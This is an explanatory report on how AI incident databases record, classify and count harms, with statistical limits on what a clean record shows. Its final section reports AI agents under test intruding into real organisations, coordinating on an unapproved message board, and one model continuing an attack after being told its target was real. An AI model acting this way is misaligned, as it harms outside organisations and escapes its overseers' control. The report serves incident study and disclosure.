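Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. The database's editors work mainly from news stories, court filings and company disclosures. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each record to have a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a harm or near miss, and at least one adequate source. Editors also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

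A near miss counts as an incident if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't. The definition normally excludes forecasts, failed laboratory tests and demonstrations without a victim. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, call it "eventy", and under it a long-term risk can't appear as an incident until some version of it happens. The editors also record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

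The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, relies on software instead. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated news. Another model uses three articles about each event to assign a type of harm and a severity.

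In September 2026 the OECD monitor held more than 17,000 incidents and hazards, about ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference probably comes from their rules for what to include. One OECD entry is a warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security, which describes no event that the AI Incident Database's editors could record. Another OECD entry, on job losses, counts as an incident although its page describes the information behind it as "unverified and anonymous".

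### Scoring severity

The AI Incident Tracker at MIT takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and adds classifications, including severity. It covered more than 1,400 incidents in June 2026, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* now puts the number at 1,600. People could hardly have rated them all by hand. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) found that only 214 incidents had labels from an earlier harm classification.

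Mylius (2025) describes the tracker's method in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. A language model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. In a separate request, the model scores the severity of each of ten types of harm using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. In spot checks, roughly 20% of incidents had a severity score that differed from a human's by one or two points.

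Human ratings are not a very reliable standard either. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently scored ten incidents on all ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but that does not require close agreement. Ten incidents are also too few for a precise comparison.

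Mylius warns that the levels aren't meant to be equivalent across types of harm, so a 4 for privacy isn't necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical injury. The Delphi panel's scale, adapted from this kind of incident classification, has the same weakness.

### What the recent records contain

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. Atherton had already sorted the 109 added between February and April. The categories changed slightly between the two, so the table combines a few:

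| Type of harm | February to April | May to July |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 22 (20%) | 27 (18%) |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 (15%) | 25 (17%) |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 10 (9%) | 19 (13%) |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 (6%) | 18 (12%) |
| Sexual abuse and intimate images | 11 (10%) | 12 (8%) |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 (11%) | 12 (8%) |
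| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or other personal harm | 9 (8%) | 11 (7%) |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 (11%) | 11 (7%) |
| Decisions by public bodies and other institutions | 7 (6%) | 8 (5%) |
| Economic harm and profiling | 3 (3%) | 5 (3%) |

These are the dates when editors added the records, and some of the events happened years earlier. Fourteen of the 25 political incidents in the second column concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had searched back through the local press there after reports of fake election videos. Without those fourteen, political misinformation would fall from second place to joint sixth.

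Fraud also ranks high across the tracker's whole database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the largest of the seven risk domains is malicious actors, and most incidents in that domain are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. People intentionally caused about half of all reported incidents.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that incidents with moderate or high scores for several types of harm almost doubled between 2023 and 2024. An earlier analysis by the initiative found just one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage. The tracker also places 5% of incidents in the European Union AI Act's prohibited category and 26% in its high-risk category, but these legal classes of AI use don't measure how much damage occurred.

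The single environmental incident in the records shows why they should not be read as a ranking. The Delphi panel gave environmental harm a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The panel may have been far too pessimistic, but even if it was right, this kind of database would miss most of the harm, because the electricity and water that data centres use every day would rarely produce an event with a date and a victim.

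### Counts, rates and amounts of harm

Each incident normally gets one record, whatever its size. In Taipei, prosecutors indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-cloning technology to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million. The AI Incident Database gives one number to this case and one to a scam in which someone used an AI-generated image of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee.

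Damage totals would be more useful than counts, but they require an estimate of how much of the damage AI added. The Taipei group had teams of people finding and persuading victims, so it might have stolen much of the money without voice cloning. AI's share could be anything from almost nothing to the full amount.

The problem is worse for Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed tens of thousands, and nobody can tell from the record how many of them a better warning would have saved.

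Databases can also miscount incidents when they group news reports. The AI Incident Database attaches later articles and lawsuits to the original record, though editors may list both a campaign and a single event within it. The OECD's software collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to record later ones as a separate event. A scandal with a long trial could therefore be counted several times in the OECD's data.

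Coverage is also uneven. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, famous companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. Harms inside private organisations or in routine administration are easier to miss. The search in Kosovo corrected some of this bias, but it also made Kosovo look unusually prone to fake political videos compared with countries searched less thoroughly.

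The databases also don't count how often people use each system without harm. Suppose one chatbot causes ten recorded injuries in 100 million conversations and another causes five in one million. The second has half as many injuries, but its injury rate per conversation is fifty times as high. Aviation statistics can be adjusted for use in this way. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

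Without that adjustment, trends are ambiguous. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that AI incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. AI may have become more dangerous, people may have used it more, or journalists may have paid more attention. The OECD (2025) observed that incidents were getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news.

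The databases are still useful because a single well-documented case is enough to prove that a harm can happen, and regulators can learn from it how the harm happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists finding new risks, testing safeguards and pricing insurance among the uses of incident reports. But pricing insurance also requires a measure of exposure, which these public databases lack.

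### Lost work: a few records, perhaps millions of people

Only five of the 148 incidents from May to July concern economic harm, and not all of those involve jobs. Yet 2% of the adults in YouGov's spring 2026 survey said they had already lost a job, hours or pay because of AI. If that share held for all of America's roughly 265 million adults, it would be about 5 million people.

With 1,099 respondents, sampling error alone gives a range of about 1.2% to 2.8%, or 3 to 7 million people. The real uncertainty is larger, because some workers may blame AI for cuts that would have happened anyway, while others may never learn that AI was the reason. The figure also counts a person who lost two hours of work a week the same as one who lost a career, and it leaves out anyone whose pay rose because of AI.

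Even so, the survey is better evidence of the extent of the harm than five database entries, because YouGov also asked people who hadn't lost work. The job loss it found is far below what the public expects, since most Americans expect AI to reduce jobs. The survey can't show whether job loss or fraud is currently worse. That would require asking the same people about both, including how much money they lost.

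### What a clean record can rule out

For a harm that has never happened, statisticians can still ask how large its probability could be. Suppose there have been *n* independent trials, each with the same probability *p* of a catastrophe, and none has occurred. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

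Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the **rule of three**. After 1,000 clean trials the bound is about 0.3%, because a higher probability would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty.

Chatbots have been widely used for about four years, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If each year is a trial, *n* is 4. The approximation is poor for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% a year. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take about 300 years without the event.

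Four years without a catastrophe therefore provide very little evidence for choosing between the forecasts. The Delphi panel's 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities over five years equals about 4.7% a year. If that rate had applied since 2022, there would still have been an 82% chance of four years without a catastrophe. At the tournament superforecasters' rate of 0.01% by 2030, that outcome was practically certain. A person who started out thinking the two rates equally plausible should now favour the lower one by about 55 to 45. This calculation ignores the two groups' different definitions of catastrophe. The record counts against extreme pessimism, since a 50% yearly risk would have left only a 6% chance of four years without a catastrophe.

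Counting conversations instead of years gives a weaker result than it seems to. A billion harmless conversations would put the bound at three catastrophes per billion, which would still allow 30 catastrophes in a year with 10 billion conversations. The bound also holds only if the conversations are independent. They aren't, because millions of people use copies of the same model, and if it has a dangerous flaw that nobody has triggered, every copy has that flaw.

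The assumption of a constant probability is even less realistic. Developers keep replacing their models, and Atherton and McGregor caution that a product may change substantially while keeping its name. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of catastrophe began at 0.1% and tripled every year as models became more capable. The chance of no catastrophe in the first four years would be 96%, but the risk would then rise to 8% in the fifth year and 24% in the sixth. A risk that fell as safeguards improved could also have produced four years without a catastrophe.

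Smaller failures also enter the record only if someone notices them. If people detect only one in ten, the upper bound on their rate is ten times as high. The record can never include human extinction, because no one would survive to record it.

### When agents under test reached real organisations

People had long predicted that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using software tools, might break into computers without authorisation. In 2026 this happened repeatedly, mostly while companies and governments were testing the agents' hacking abilities.

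OpenAI disclosed in July that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood Research, which examined the case with OpenAI's cooperation, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had approved. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also investigated. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models. OpenAI chose the period under review, and the review did not cover earlier incidents in training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

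Anthropic has disclosed at least four cases of its models hacking outside systems, according to The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents accessed confidential Indian business records, CERT-In says*. The same article reports that CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, said agents being tested had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. OpenAI apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian government website.

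Testers' own mistakes sometimes contributed to the incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the security company's staff invented a business name that happened to match a real web domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the models tried to get into the real domain.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in late July. Willison (2026) quotes its finding of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 test attempts. None of the actions succeeded, and the Institute knew of no real-world harm. It urged caution in interpreting the finding, partly because its test design had contributed and the models weren't commercially available in that configuration.

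These cases give cause for worry because the failures involved several developers and testers, so one company's carelessness can't explain them all. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic's model continued an attack after being told that its target was a real person outside the test. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, the model began the attack in 83% of runs. More capable agents with the same tendency could do much more damage.

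The same events can also be read as reassuring. Testers had often switched off the safeguards that ordinary users' models have, and many of the attempts failed. The known damage was limited, and companies disclosed the incidents and let outsiders examine some of them. In Anthropic's replays, three other models began the attack in only 0 to 13% of runs, so building capable agents doesn't inevitably produce this behaviour.

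The claim that such failures get detected is weaker than it looks, because the public record contains only detected ones. In India, none of the affected organisations noticed the intrusions, and all of them learned of them from the AI companies. This is evidence that developers can detect intrusions by their own agents, but not that victims can. Criminals who use agents won't warn the victims. CERT-In separately found attackers using freely available AI tools for profit, some of whom needed only hours for attacks that once took days.

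The incidents should raise estimates of how likely small losses of control are, since such losses have now happened. How much they should raise the estimate for a catastrophe depends on whether monitoring improves faster than the agents do. A developer could measure part of this by having a separate team stage intrusions and counting how many the developer's monitors catch. Testing with the usual safeguards on would also help. In late October, agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Trajectory said the agents were publicly available models, though Epoch hasn't verified this.
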